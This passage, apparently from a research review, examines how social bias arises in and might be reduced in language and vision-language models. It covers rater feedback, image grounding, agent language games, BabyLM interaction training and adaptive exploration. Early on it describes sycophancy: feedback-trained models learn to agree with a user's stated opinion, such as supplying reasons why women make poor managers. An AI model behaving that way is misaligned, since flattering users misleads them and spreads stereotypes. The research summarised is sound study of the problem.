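Raters can also pass on their mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people share, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Feedback achieves this only if the raters recognise the misconception. Suppose a model is equally likely to give the misconception and the truth, and 60% of raters prefer the misconception, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, the formula raises those odds to the power of 10, so it predicts that the model will favour the misconception by about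 58 to 1. If the shared mistake is a stereotype, feedback makes the bias worse.

A related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. People often like answers that confirm what they already believe. If raters reward such answers, the model learns to agree with the opinion in the prompt, whether or not it is right. Someone who asks why women make poor managers might then receive a list of reasons. Raters who mark down open stereotypes discourage such answers, so the model's response depends on whether raters favor agreement more than they penalize stereotypes.

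Training a model to follow instructions can have the same effect. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT models produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size, because human feedback had made them better at doing what users asked.

### How rating differs from conversation

In situated interaction, if a listener misunderstands a request and fetches the wrong box, both partners can see that something has gone wrong. A rater doesn't act on the answers, so misunderstandings aren't exposed in this way. The rater reads two finished answers to a prompt that usually came from someone else and marks one as better. Often the training data is a fixed collection of such choices, so the rater never interacts with the model being trained.

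A rater's choice between two answers also gives the model little information. If the rater prefers the answer without a stereotype, the reason may be the stereotype, the length or the tone, and the model has no way to find out which. A conversation partner could object to the stereotype itself, and the model could check whether it had interpreted the objection correctly. This might make bias easier to correct, as Beuls and Van Eecke expect.

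Rating has one advantage over their proposal, though. A rater can mark down a stereotype even if it would have helped two partners communicate, because the rater's task is to judge the answer, not to use it. Developers can also instruct raters to look for stereotypes.

Neither method makes unequal treatment easy to notice. When a model suggests a job as a cook to an applicant who writes in African American English, the applicant does not learn that it would have suggested a more prestigious job to someone who wrote the same thing in standard English. The applicant may find the suggestion reasonable. Hofmann and colleagues could detect the difference only because they gave the model both versions.

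## What adding images changes

Pairing words with pictures is the simplest form of grounding. It needs no conversation partner, and the web has billions of captioned pictures. If language models have stereotypes because they learn without contact with the world, models that also train on pictures should have weaker ones.

### One space for words and pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding and the other does the same for a caption. Both embeddings have the same length, so a program can calculate the cosine similarity between them. During training, the networks receive a batch of pictures and captions and have to match them. The probability they give to caption j for picture i is

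P(j | i) = exp(cos(i, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(i, k) / τ)

The sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose a photograph of a nurse has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, "a nurse at work", and 0.1 with the only other caption, "a plumber at work". With τ at 0.1, the right caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. Training pushes this probability towards 1 by moving the photograph closer to its own caption and away from the other.

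If most photographs of nurses show women, their captions also move closer to pictures of women. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) measures such links by comparing how close a phrase about a job is to photographs of men's and women's faces. The method is much like the WEAT, with faces in place of gendered words.

Developers build most chatbots that accept pictures by taking a trained language model, attaching a network that turns patches of a picture into embeddings, and training the combination further. These embeddings pass through the same layers as words, so the combined model starts out with whatever associations the language model learned from text.

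Pictures could still correct these associations if text and pictures err in different directions. Suppose 75% of the people in an occupation are women, but the estimate from text is 90% and the estimate from pictures is 60%. A model that averaged the two estimates would be right. If the estimate from pictures were 85%, the average would be 87.5%, which is further from the truth than the pictures alone. Guilbeault and colleagues found that online images and text both associate women with youth, so for age the errors are in the same direction.

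### Adding pictures to the association test

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) ran the first direct test of this hope in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*. They studied VisualBERT and ViLBERT, early models that process a sentence and a picture together, so the embedding of *lawyer* depends on whether the picture shows, for example, a female lawyer or a male teacher.

The researchers extended the WEAT to ask three questions. To test whether the models were biased, they combined the results for pictures of both groups. To test whether a picture can override a stereotype, they compared *man* only with pictures of men and *woman* only with pictures of women, using the same roles for both. Finally, they measured how much the associations changed between pictures that supported a stereotype and pictures that contradicted it, which indicates whether the bias comes from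 vision or language.

This required 10,228 pictures. COCO and Conceptual Captions, two collections that the models had trained on, contained so little variety of gender and race that the researchers could build only two of the tests from them. They found pictures for the full set of tests on Google Images. These are some of the effect sizes for single words, on the WEAT's scale:

| Association | Model | Pictures of both groups | Pictures of the matching group only |
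|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | VisualBERT | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gender and occupation | ViLBERT | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Gender and career or family | VisualBERT | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gender and career or family | ViLBERT | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Race and pleasantness | VisualBERT | 0.23 | 1.55 |
| Race and pleasantness | ViLBERT | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that models trained on images and text were at least as biased as text-only models, and that pictures that contradicted a bias mostly failed to remove it. They suggest that image collections may add bias because they are smaller and less diverse than text collections. However, they took the text-only results from an earlier study of other models, so the difference may not come from the pictures. Some of their tests also showed no bias or the reverse of the expected bias.

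Their answer to the third question is less convincing. They attribute most of the bias to language, because changing the pictures rarely had a significant effect. But when they tested ViLBERT on pictures from Conceptual Captions, the effect for gender and occupation was at least 1.80, close to the maximum of 2.

Later studies suggest that how much of the gender bias lies in the vision part depends on the model. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found more gender bias in the vision part of CLIP than in its text part, but the reverse in PaliGemma 2, a Google model. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced about 30% of the gender effect to the vision layers in LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and 44% to 48% in its successor, LLaVA-NeXT.

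### The same language model with and without pictures

A cleaner test compares a vision-language model with the text-only model its developers built it from. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) includes one such comparison for social bias. The researchers attached a photograph of the supposed user to a request for a story about an imaginary person, then checked whether the character's job and personality depended on the user's gender. The stories were often about mechanics when the photograph showed a man and about nurses when it showed a woman.

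On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 100, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.3. Its text-only base, which was given the user's gender in a sentence rather than shown a face, scored 21.4. The increase could come from training on pictures or from the change of cue, because a face conveys more than a sentence about gender. It is also small compared with the range across the 20 vision-language models that Hirota and colleagues tested, from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for the open model InternVL3.5-14B. GPT-5 scored 14.5.

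Other matched comparisons test knowledge. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,400 questions that people can answer from experience, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. In four pairs of models, training on pictures raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The best model reached 69%, compared with 86% for people. Yang and colleagues think still pictures with captions convey mostly surface features, and recommend training on video and interaction with an environment.

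In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models, each with one text-only model and one vision-language model. They gave the models written descriptions of scenes, without pictures, and asked questions that required knowing, for example, that a dog is an animal. The vision-language model did better in six pairs. But when asked directly whether one thing was a kind of another, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The similarities between concepts were also almost the same in both models of each pair, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99.

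Qin and colleagues conclude that training on pictures helps a model use its knowledge of categories but hardly changes that knowledge. The study did not test whether stereotypes behave the same way. If they do, training on pictures would leave the associations between words in place and affect only when a model uses them.

### The same question in words and in pictures

Researchers have more often compared how a single model responds to text and to pictures. In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) turned 12,640 ambiguous items from BBQ into pictures. For example, one item stated that a man and a woman were late for a meeting. The new version shows the two people and asks which one was the secretary, and the right answer is still "unknown".

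Across 23 open models, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 79% with text to 50% with pictures. Every model got worse, but by very different amounts. The share fell from 95% to 85% in Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 91% to 38% in InternVL3.5-38B. The seven models the researchers checked could tell which person belonged to which group more than 90% of the time, so misreading the pictures does not explain the drop.

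When the models did choose a person, the choice matched the stereotype 85% of the time with text and 73% with pictures. Multiplying these averages gives a rough picture of all the answers:

| Answer | Text (%) | Pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 79 | 50 |
| Stereotyped | 18 | 36 |
| Against the stereotype | 3 | 14 |

Stereotyped answers doubled, but answers against the stereotype grew even faster. The models therefore guessed more in both directions, which suggests they had learned to decline such questions mainly when asked in text.

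*Edu-MMBias* (2026), a test of bias in education, supports this reading. GPT-4o showed almost no bias when given written descriptions of people but much more when given pictures, especially about race, social class and health. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar gap between naming a group and writing in its dialect. In both cases, post-training seems to have reduced bias for one way of indicating a group but not for another.

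Part of the effect of adding pictures does not depend on what they show. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), every model favoured men on one measure when given a blank picture, although several, including GPT-4o, favoured women when given text alone or a real picture.

A similar preference for men appeared when Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four open models pictures of workers whose faces were hidden. Asked to describe the picture, most of the models avoided mentioning gender. Asked to guess, they usually chose "male", even for jobs that mostly women do:

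| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Guesses of "male", range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88–97 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72–97 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12–40 |

For hairdressers and some other occupations, the models' internal activity leaned female in the middle layers, but this leaning largely disappeared before the output. When the researchers gave the models the names of female-dominated occupations without pictures, the female leaning grew stronger in the late layers. The pictures therefore pushed the models' guesses past the true figures, towards men, instead of making the text-based association more accurate.

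An image generator made most of the pictures. A person removed those with visible signs of gender, but some figures may still have had a typically male build. Real photographs of nurses and construction workers gave similar results, though, so the generator is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### What captions leave out

A photograph shows far more than its caption mentions, but the caption largely determines what a model learns to connect with words. Kamath and colleagues argue that Grice's maxims apply to captions too. Someone captioning a photo of two pets writes "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat to the left of a dog" because readers rarely care about the positions.

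The researchers searched LAION, a collection of about two billion pictures and captions from the web, for four things that people tend to omit: spatial relations, numbers of objects, negations, and what happens before or after. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation and 0.1% a negation that matches the picture. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word *black*.

Models trained on such captions did badly on simple tests of these skills, and open models scored on average 54 percentage points below people. Making CLIP larger and training it on more data hardly improved its handling of space, time or negation. Its counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help, so speakers of those languages seem to leave out the same things.

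The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best ones with undisclosed training data had already almost caught up on spatial relations. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%, but no model exceeded 65% on negation.

Changing the instructions to the people who write captions worked better than scale. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions and counted how many captions contained each kind of information:

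| Instructions | Space | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's, with no request for these details | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| PixMo's, with a request for counts and positions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| The researchers' own, with a request for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

They then fine-tuned a model on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples.

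These results give some support to learning through conversation. People leave out information because nobody has asked for it, and a learner that can ask "How many?" gives them a reason to supply it. But the caption writers could see the answers in the photographs, whereas most people in the invented town know about its thefts only from the newspaper.

### Why colour is easier than occupation

Images have corrected one error in text, about the usual colours of objects, quite well. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention an object's usual colour. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 kinds of object have each of 11 colours, then tested whether a small network could predict these ratings from models' text embeddings.

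For objects that the added network had not encountered, CLIP's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model. CLIP received only phrases such as "a photo of an apple" in this test, so it must have learned the colours earlier. The models also differed in their training text and design, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

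Making text-only models larger also helps. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested larger text-only models on the same objects. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books is right 44% of the time. Given five examples, GPT-3 was right 82% of the time and Google's PaLM 81%. Smaller models in the same families did much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may use clues from longer passages or from words such as *most*.

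Colour is a favourable case for adding images because a photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not the caption mentions it. People's choice of which bananas to photograph matters little when almost all bananas are yellow. Suppose a town has 900 yellow bananas and 100 green ones, and people are twice as likely to photograph a green one. Photographs of yellow bananas would still outnumber those of green ones by about 9 to 2.

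Now suppose the town has 300 female and 700 male surgeons, and websites are three times as likely to show a man. Women make up 30% of the surgeons but only 12.5% of those in the pictures:

300 / (300 + 3 × 700) = 0.125

A model can recognise every face correctly and still learn the wrong share of people in each group if the websites that supplied its pictures over-represent some groups. Adding more pictures from the same websites would not correct this.

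Many stereotypes also concern qualities that a photograph cannot show, such as competence or honesty. A model has to get these from the caption or infer them from clothes and surroundings. Colour can also carry a social association. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed a nurse's uniform from blue to pink, one model's internal leaning towards female more than doubled. A pink hat roughly halved the male leaning for construction workers. The models probably learned this association from a culture that markets pink to women and girls.

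### From web pictures to a child's view

A camera on a child's head avoids some of this selection, because nobody picks the scenes for an audience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of this kind of video from one child between 6 and 25 months old. They trained a network to match about 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances the child heard, using the same kind of matching as CLIP. Given a word such as *ball* and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

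The experiment shows that a model can connect some words with objects using a small part of one child's experience. People could read all 37,500 utterances, which makes the data much easier to inspect than a web corpus. The study did not test social bias, and one household is a poor sample of society, since a child may see only one parent cook and rarely meet a surgeon.

The recordings also include conversations, but the network took no part in them. When the child misunderstood a word, a parent could notice and explain it again, but the network's mistakes had no effect on what the parents said next.

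## Agents that learn language by communicating in a shared scene

In the experiments that Beuls and Van Eecke offer as an alternative to text prediction, software agents talk to each other about objects they can both perceive, and they adjust their words when a listener picks the wrong object. These experiments are the closest thing to a working version of the proposed remedy for bias.

### Guessing intentions and finding patterns

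The agents have simple versions of two skills that Beuls and Van Eecke attribute to children. Intention reading is guessing from the situation what a speaker means, and pattern finding is working out what similar utterances have in common. Each skill makes the other easier. For example, if a child has already extracted *bear* from "bear gone" and then hears a parent who wants the toy say "gimme bear", the child only has to work out what "gimme" adds.

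The agents correct their wrong guesses by playing language games, which are repeated, scripted exchanges about a scene. They adjust their words after each success or failure.

### One game, step by step

In the first experiment, designed by Botoko Ekila and colleagues, ten agents start without any words and perceive each object as a list of measurements. In one version, the objects are geometric shapes in computer-generated images, and the 20 measurements include colour, area, position and number of edges.

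To start a game, the program draws three to ten objects as the scene and picks one agent as speaker and another as listener. It tells only the speaker which object is the topic. The speaker must choose a word that gets the listener to point to that object.

Each word in an agent's vocabulary has a concept and a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the word has worked so far. For every measurement i, the concept stores a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight ω, which says how much the measurement matters. The agent calculates how well an object X fits a concept c as

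sim(c, X) = Σᵢ (ωᵢ / Σⱼ ωⱼ) × exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the object's own value. A measurement that matches exactly contributes its full share of the weight, and one that is off by one spread contributes 37% of it. Suppose the word *walibu* depends mostly on size and slightly on redness (the numbers are invented):

| | Size | Redness | Similarity to *walibu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: typical value (spread, weight) | 0.20 (0.05, 0.9) | 0.80 (0.10, 0.1) | |
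| Topic | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Other object | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The speaker considers only words that fit the topic better than they fit any other object. It multiplies each word's lead by the word's score and picks the word with the highest result. *Walibu* has a lead of 0.68 and a score of 0.5, so it gets 0.34. A word with a lead of 0.40 and a score of 0.9 gets 0.36, so the speaker would choose that word instead. If no word qualifies, the speaker invents one and stores the topic's measurements as the new word's concept.

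The listener points to the object that best fits its own concept of the word, or signals that it does not know the word. The speaker then signals success or failure and points to the topic.

After a success, both agents raise the word's score by 0.1 and slightly lower the scores of other words that would also have singled out the topic. They move their concepts towards the topic's measurements and give more weight to the measurements that best set the topic apart in this scene, and less to the rest. After a failure, both lower the word's score by 0.1, and the listener moves its concept towards the topic. A listener that did not know the word adds it to its vocabulary, with the topic as the first example.

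The researchers ran 1,000,000 games in each of three worlds, then tested the agents on new objects:

| World | Measurements per object | Success (%) | Listener would have used the same word (%) | Words per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 20 | 99.65 | 93.86 | 47 |
| Wine samples | 11 | 99.74 | 88.67 | 53 |
| Card payments | 28 | 99.67 | 87.72 | 51 |

In the world of shapes, the agents succeeded about 90% of the time after 50,000 games. By then each agent was using about 90 words, and the number fell as the agents settled on common ones. The words reflect what the agents had to tell apart. In the wine world, for example, *zapose* came to stand for about 12 grams of residual sugar per litre, which is typical of medium-dry wine.

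### Learning what questions mean

The second experiment has one tutor and one learner, and the language is English. The learner already has concepts for colours, sizes and materials. It can also perform basic operations, such as finding the objects in an image, keeping those of one type and counting them.

The tutor asks, "How many blocks are there?" The learner does not understand, so the tutor gives the answer, 4. The learner searches for a series of operations that produces 4 in this scene, such as finding the objects, keeping the cubes and counting them. It stores this series as the meaning of the whole question. Later it hears "How many spheres are there?" and works out the meaning in the same way. It then compares the two questions and extracts the pattern "How many Xs are there?" and separate meanings for *block* and *sphere*.

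The guess could easily be wrong. If the first scene also contained four red objects, counting them would give the right answer too. In a later scene with three blocks and five red objects, that interpretation would give the wrong answer and lower the learner's score. The learner reached full success after about 25,000 games.

This kind of correction needs scenes in which the right and wrong meanings lead to different answers. If every block were red and no other object was, the learner could keep counting red objects without ever making a mistake.

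### A word for size that picks out spheres

The word *demoxu*, from the world of shapes, shows how a correlated feature can enter a concept that comes from perception. One agent's concept of *demoxu* gives weight to only three measurements, all of size: the area of the object (typically 1,344 pixels), the area of the rectangle around it (1,574 pixels) and the object's share of the image (about 1%). Yet the agent used the word for small spheres 73% of the time.

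The world also contains small cubes and cylinders, so size alone does not explain this. The concept probably reflects shape through the combination of the two areas. An object with the typical values fills 85% of its bounding rectangle, and a circle fills 79% of the square around it. The concept therefore contains a clue to roundness, although it gives no weight to the number of edges.

Although the agents could perceive the objects, their word for small things mostly picked out spheres, because using shape as an indirect clue helped them communicate. That bias is harmless, but a program that judges people can cause harm by using an indirect clue in the same way, as when it infers gender from sporting vocabulary.

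### Which correlations survive

The game discards some correlations that a model of text would keep, such as the one between *nurse* and *she*, because a measurement keeps its weight only if it regularly helps to single out the topic.

After a successful game, the weight of a helpful measurement moves one step up an S-shaped scale, and the weight of an unhelpful one moves five steps down. A measurement therefore has to help in more than five out of six successful games (83%) to keep its weight in the long run.

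Suppose agents played the game in a hospital. Each scene contains a nurse, who is the topic, and two doctors, and 90% of the nurses are women. Gender helps to single out the nurse only if the nurse is a woman and both doctors are men. If 64% of doctors are men, as in the United States in 2021, this happens in

0.9 × 0.64² ≈ 37%

of the games. Gender would lose its weight, and the agents would have to rely on something else, such as uniforms. If 98% of doctors were men, gender would help in 0.9 × 0.98² ≈ 86% of the games and become part of what the word means.

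This is an advantage over learning from co-occurrence, and Beuls and Van Eecke could emphasize it more. But it protects people least where jobs are most segregated, and it affects only what words mean. An agent that used *nurse* without regard to gender could still predict that a particular nurse is a woman if another part of the system had counted how many of the nurses it met were women.

### Whether such biases would be easier to correct

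Beuls and Van Eecke did not measure bias in either experiment, but they expect any biases that the agents pick up from their environment to be easier to mitigate. The experiments give some support for this expectation, because researchers can read the agents' concepts and choose the scenes.

An agent's concept is much easier to interpret than the billions of weights in a language model, but reading it can still miss a bias. Anyone who read the concept of *demoxu* would think the word was about size. The researchers found its bias towards spheres only when they analysed how the agent used it. People can test a language model's behaviour too.

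Choosing the scenes is a stronger remedy. A designer who wanted *demoxu* to lose its link with spheres could add many scenes in which a small sphere appears beside a small cube with the same two areas. The agents could no longer use the word to tell the two objects apart and would need other words. But the designer would first have to know which link was unwanted, just as Resnik's definition of harmful bias requires a list of information that a system should not use.

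Scenes are easy to choose when a program generates them from a few rules. Scenes with real people would have to come from photographs, recordings or encounters, which over-represent some groups. An agent might also need a great many such scenes. Each agent played about 200,000 of the million games and ended with about 50 words, although most of the progress came early. Beuls and Van Eecke do not present the experiments as a practical alternative to language models.

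Small text corpora also give researchers this kind of control. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes a model trained on 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the corpus about 59% longer. With longer training, the model performed nearly as well as before and had clearly lower bias scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet combined. Adding the same number of random duplicates reduced the scores only a little.

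Such an experiment takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for a similar standard model. The two collections of sentence pairs have the weaknesses described earlier, but the random duplicates make it unlikely that the extra text alone explains the result. Mitigation did not require agents to communicate with each other, and it was easier here because the corpus was small enough to change and the model took little computing time to retrain.

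### From shapes to faces

The worlds of shapes, wines and payments contain no social groups, so they cannot show how agents would talk about people. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same research group, comes closer. Small neural networks played a similar game with several sets of pictures, including one of 202,000 celebrity photographs. With these photographs, the speaker had to single out one face among ten.

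After two million games, ten agents succeeded 97% of the time. They mostly used about 36 symbols, and two agents shown the same scene chose the same symbol 83% of the time. The researchers then compared the symbols with attributes that people had labelled in the photographs, such as hair colour and age. The agents had never received these labels.

The symbols stood for combinations of attributes. The agents tended to use symbol 93 for faces that were male, grey-haired and no longer young, and symbol 71 for faces that were young, smiling and blond. They didn't need a symbol that meant only "old" or only "male", because a combination often picks out one face among ten more reliably than a single attribute does.

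This resembles the link between men and older age that Guilbeault and colleagues found in online images, including photographs of celebrities. But it is not yet evidence of bias, because a symbol for older men may be useful. To find out whether the agents exaggerate the link, researchers could check how often the agents use symbol 93 for grey-haired women and compare this with the photographs. Toquebiau and colleagues analysed what the symbols mean but did not run this test.

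The move to faces also made the concepts harder to interpret, because each agent's concepts are now spread over the weights of a network. The researchers had to infer them from behaviour using the labelled attributes, and they note that the symbols may also encode unlabelled features, such as lighting or background colour. The agents that could learn about social groups therefore lack much of the transparency that made the earlier ones promising.

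After a failure, only the listener learns, because the design treats the speaker's choice as valid. Listeners also learn to imitate speakers, which makes the language more uniform. In a simpler world of colours, a newcomer needed about 10,000 games to learn the language of agents trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strong. If a uniform language contained a skewed bundle, newcomers would probably learn that bundle just as quickly.

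In both versions of the game, a listener may fail to understand a word, but it has no way to object to one it understands. A person who hears "the old man" can identify the right face and still say the description is rude. Without such objections, nothing in the agents' training could teach them which accurate descriptions people resent.

### Communicative success as a reward

In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) designed a communication game that language models play in English, without pictures. The speaker, a small language model, reads a passage and summarises it. The listener, another model, receives only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The speaker gets a higher reward the more the listener's answer overlaps with the correct one.

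A speaker could earn high rewards by copying the whole passage. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty, which in one version depended on length:

score = (1 − λ) × overlap − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, the penalty depended on how improbable the listener found the summary.

The game did not improve the speaker's grammar in any version. When the speaker had learned from only 70 million tokens of text, its rewards never rose and its output soon turned into nonsense. A speaker with full pre-training earned higher rewards when there was no length penalty, but its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%. With a strong length penalty, it dropped words such as *the* and *of*. The training lasted only 240 steps, so these results do not rule out that a longer or better-designed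 game would help.

Stöpler and colleagues did not measure social bias, but their formula suggests how such a game could preserve it. Suppose the listener assumes that nurses are women, and the question asks for the gender of a nurse in a 20-word passage. The summary takes eight words without the gender and nine with it. With λ at 0.1, a correct answer with full overlap gives these scores:

| Nurse in the passage | Summary omits gender | Summary mentions gender |
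|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.860 | 0.855 |
| Man | −0.040 | 0.855 |

The speaker does best if it mentions gender only when the nurse is a man, because the listener otherwise assumes the nurse is a woman. It therefore learns the reporting bias that Grice's maxims would predict. Communication succeeds every time, so training gives no signal to change either model.

### People and models building a language

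A human partner could in principle supply what another model lacks. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), 45 people learned invented words such as *watopo* for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number, then used the words to pick out pictures for a partner. Thirty played in pairs, and the other 15 played with Llama 3 70B, although the researchers told them their partner was a person.

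Both kinds of pairs developed vocabularies that worked. When a person played with the model, their language was more like that of two people than that of two models. Languages developed by two models varied less and more often used one word for different pictures.

The model therefore adapted to human preferences, but only through the prompt, which listed the current words and whether each had worked in the previous attempt. The model's weights never changed. The "inductive biases" that Kouwenhoven and colleagues studied are preferences for certain kinds of language, such as short or regular words. The pictures contained no people, so the experiment does not show what would happen to stereotypes. A model that adapts this readily might adopt a partner's stereotypes along with the partner's words.

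### Teachers for small language models

The most organised attempt to add interaction to language-model training was part of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on at most 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced an interaction track in which a small student model could learn from a larger teacher model. The teacher's text counted towards the student's 100 million words, and the student could not use the teacher's weights or probabilities.

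The organisers' example for the track had 20 rounds. In each round, the student continued pieces of text, and a teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, revised the continuations for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the revised text and learned to prefer the teacher's version to its own. The call also described a reward based on conversations between children and caregivers, which favoured utterances unlikely to prompt caregiver feedback such as a request for clarification.

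The teacher's corrections give the student something passive reading does not, which is feedback on its own writing. But the two models share no scene, and the student does not need its words to achieve anything. It learns to write more like a model that also learned from text, and may pick up that model's associations. A teacher that corrects grammar could also treat features of African American English as mistakes.

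Conversation was hard for such small models. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked one what it liked to do in summer. It replied "What's the matter?" and continued with what reads like film dialogue. Training on a teacher's improved replies made its answers more grammatical and cohesive, but it still had trouble responding directly to what its partner had said. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level added little.

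Other teams changed the training text or the reward. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained only on conversations between children and caregivers. It predicted realistic replies better than a standard model did, but neither dialogue training nor reinforcement learning was enough to make the model communicative. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a Llama model acted as the teacher and scored stories written by the student model.

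One interactive approach was among the winners of the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores were generally higher in the main text-only track. The organisers dropped the separate interaction track the next year. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that it had attracted too few entries and that none had outperformed the models in the main track. Participants may still use interaction in the remaining tracks.

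The interaction track revealed one problem related to bias. Models trained on the competition's corpus could produce toxic text and hate speech, which made it hard to sustain conversations between student and teacher. A later analysis found toxic language in 3.1% of the corpus's sentences, compared with 0.95% in a reconstruction of the text used to train BERT. The organisers did not rely on interaction to solve the problem and instead released a cleaned corpus, which was practical because the corpus had only 100 million words.

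Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a model's social bias before and after interactive training of this kind. The BabyLM competition tests models on grammar, world knowledge and similarity to human readers, but not on stereotypes. A comparison would take little work, since researchers have already run the stereotype benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet on BabyLM models that learned from text.

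It would also need to control for language ability. Across nine such models, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found a correlation of 0.83 between language performance and measured bias. If interaction made a student better at English, its bias score might rise for that reason alone, so the fair comparison is with a text-only model that is equally good at English.

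## How interaction creates and reduces stereotypes

In some experiments outside language learning, interaction led people and language models to treat identical groups differently.

### Settling on the first group that works

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argue that people can form false stereotypes just by choosing whom to deal with and wanting those dealings to go well. In this process, called adaptive exploration, people try a group, stay with it if it treats them well, and learn little about the others. Psychologists usually explain false stereotypes by people's wish to favour their own group, or by limits on attention and memory, but the paper argues that neither is necessary.

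In their model, a decision-maker keeps an estimate of how likely each group is to help:

estimate = (times helped + 1) / (times asked + 2)

A group that the decision-maker has never asked therefore starts at 0.5. Before each choice, the decision-maker randomly draws a plausible value for each group, from a range that narrows with experience, and asks the group with the highest value. This method, called Thompson sampling, is a good way to collect as much help as possible over time.

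In this example, members of both groups, A and B, help 90% of the time, and the decision-maker happens to ask A first. The last column follows from the model's formulas.

| Experience so far | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Chance of asking B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A helped once | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33% |
| A helped twice | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% |
| A helped 9 times out of 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 17% |
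| The same, and B helped once | 0.83 | 0.67 | 29% |
| The same, but B refused once | 0.83 | 0.33 | 4% |

After ten rounds with A, the estimate for A is nearly right and the estimate for B is far too low. B refuses 10% of the time, and a single refusal almost ends the contact, so the decision-maker may never find out that B is just as helpful. The decision-maker loses nothing by sticking with A, because B is no better, but if the choice is about jobs, the members of B lose out.

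Bai, Fiske and Griffiths simulated 50 games of 40 rounds each, in which a decision-maker chose among four equally helpful groups. The decision-maker mostly dealt with one group and rated it above the others. Its estimates were more accurate when it picked groups at random. It also estimated most groups well when their success rates differed, ranging from 10% to 90%. The false stereotypes arose when every group was so good that the decision-maker had little reason to try others.

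Two online experiments with 2,404 people reproduced the effect. In the first, participants visited a fictional city with four invented groups. In each of 40 rounds, they chose someone to help with their business and earned a cent if it succeeded. Afterwards they estimated how often each group would help. Their estimates for groups they had hardly met may reflect ignorance more than prejudice, and they might have answered "I don't know" if that had been an option, but they still chose the groups unequally.

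These participants had a goal, interacted with others directly and saw the result each time, all of which Beuls and Van Eecke say language models lack. Their false beliefs about the groups came from how they used accurate feedback, not from misleading newspaper reports.

### Language models that assign jobs

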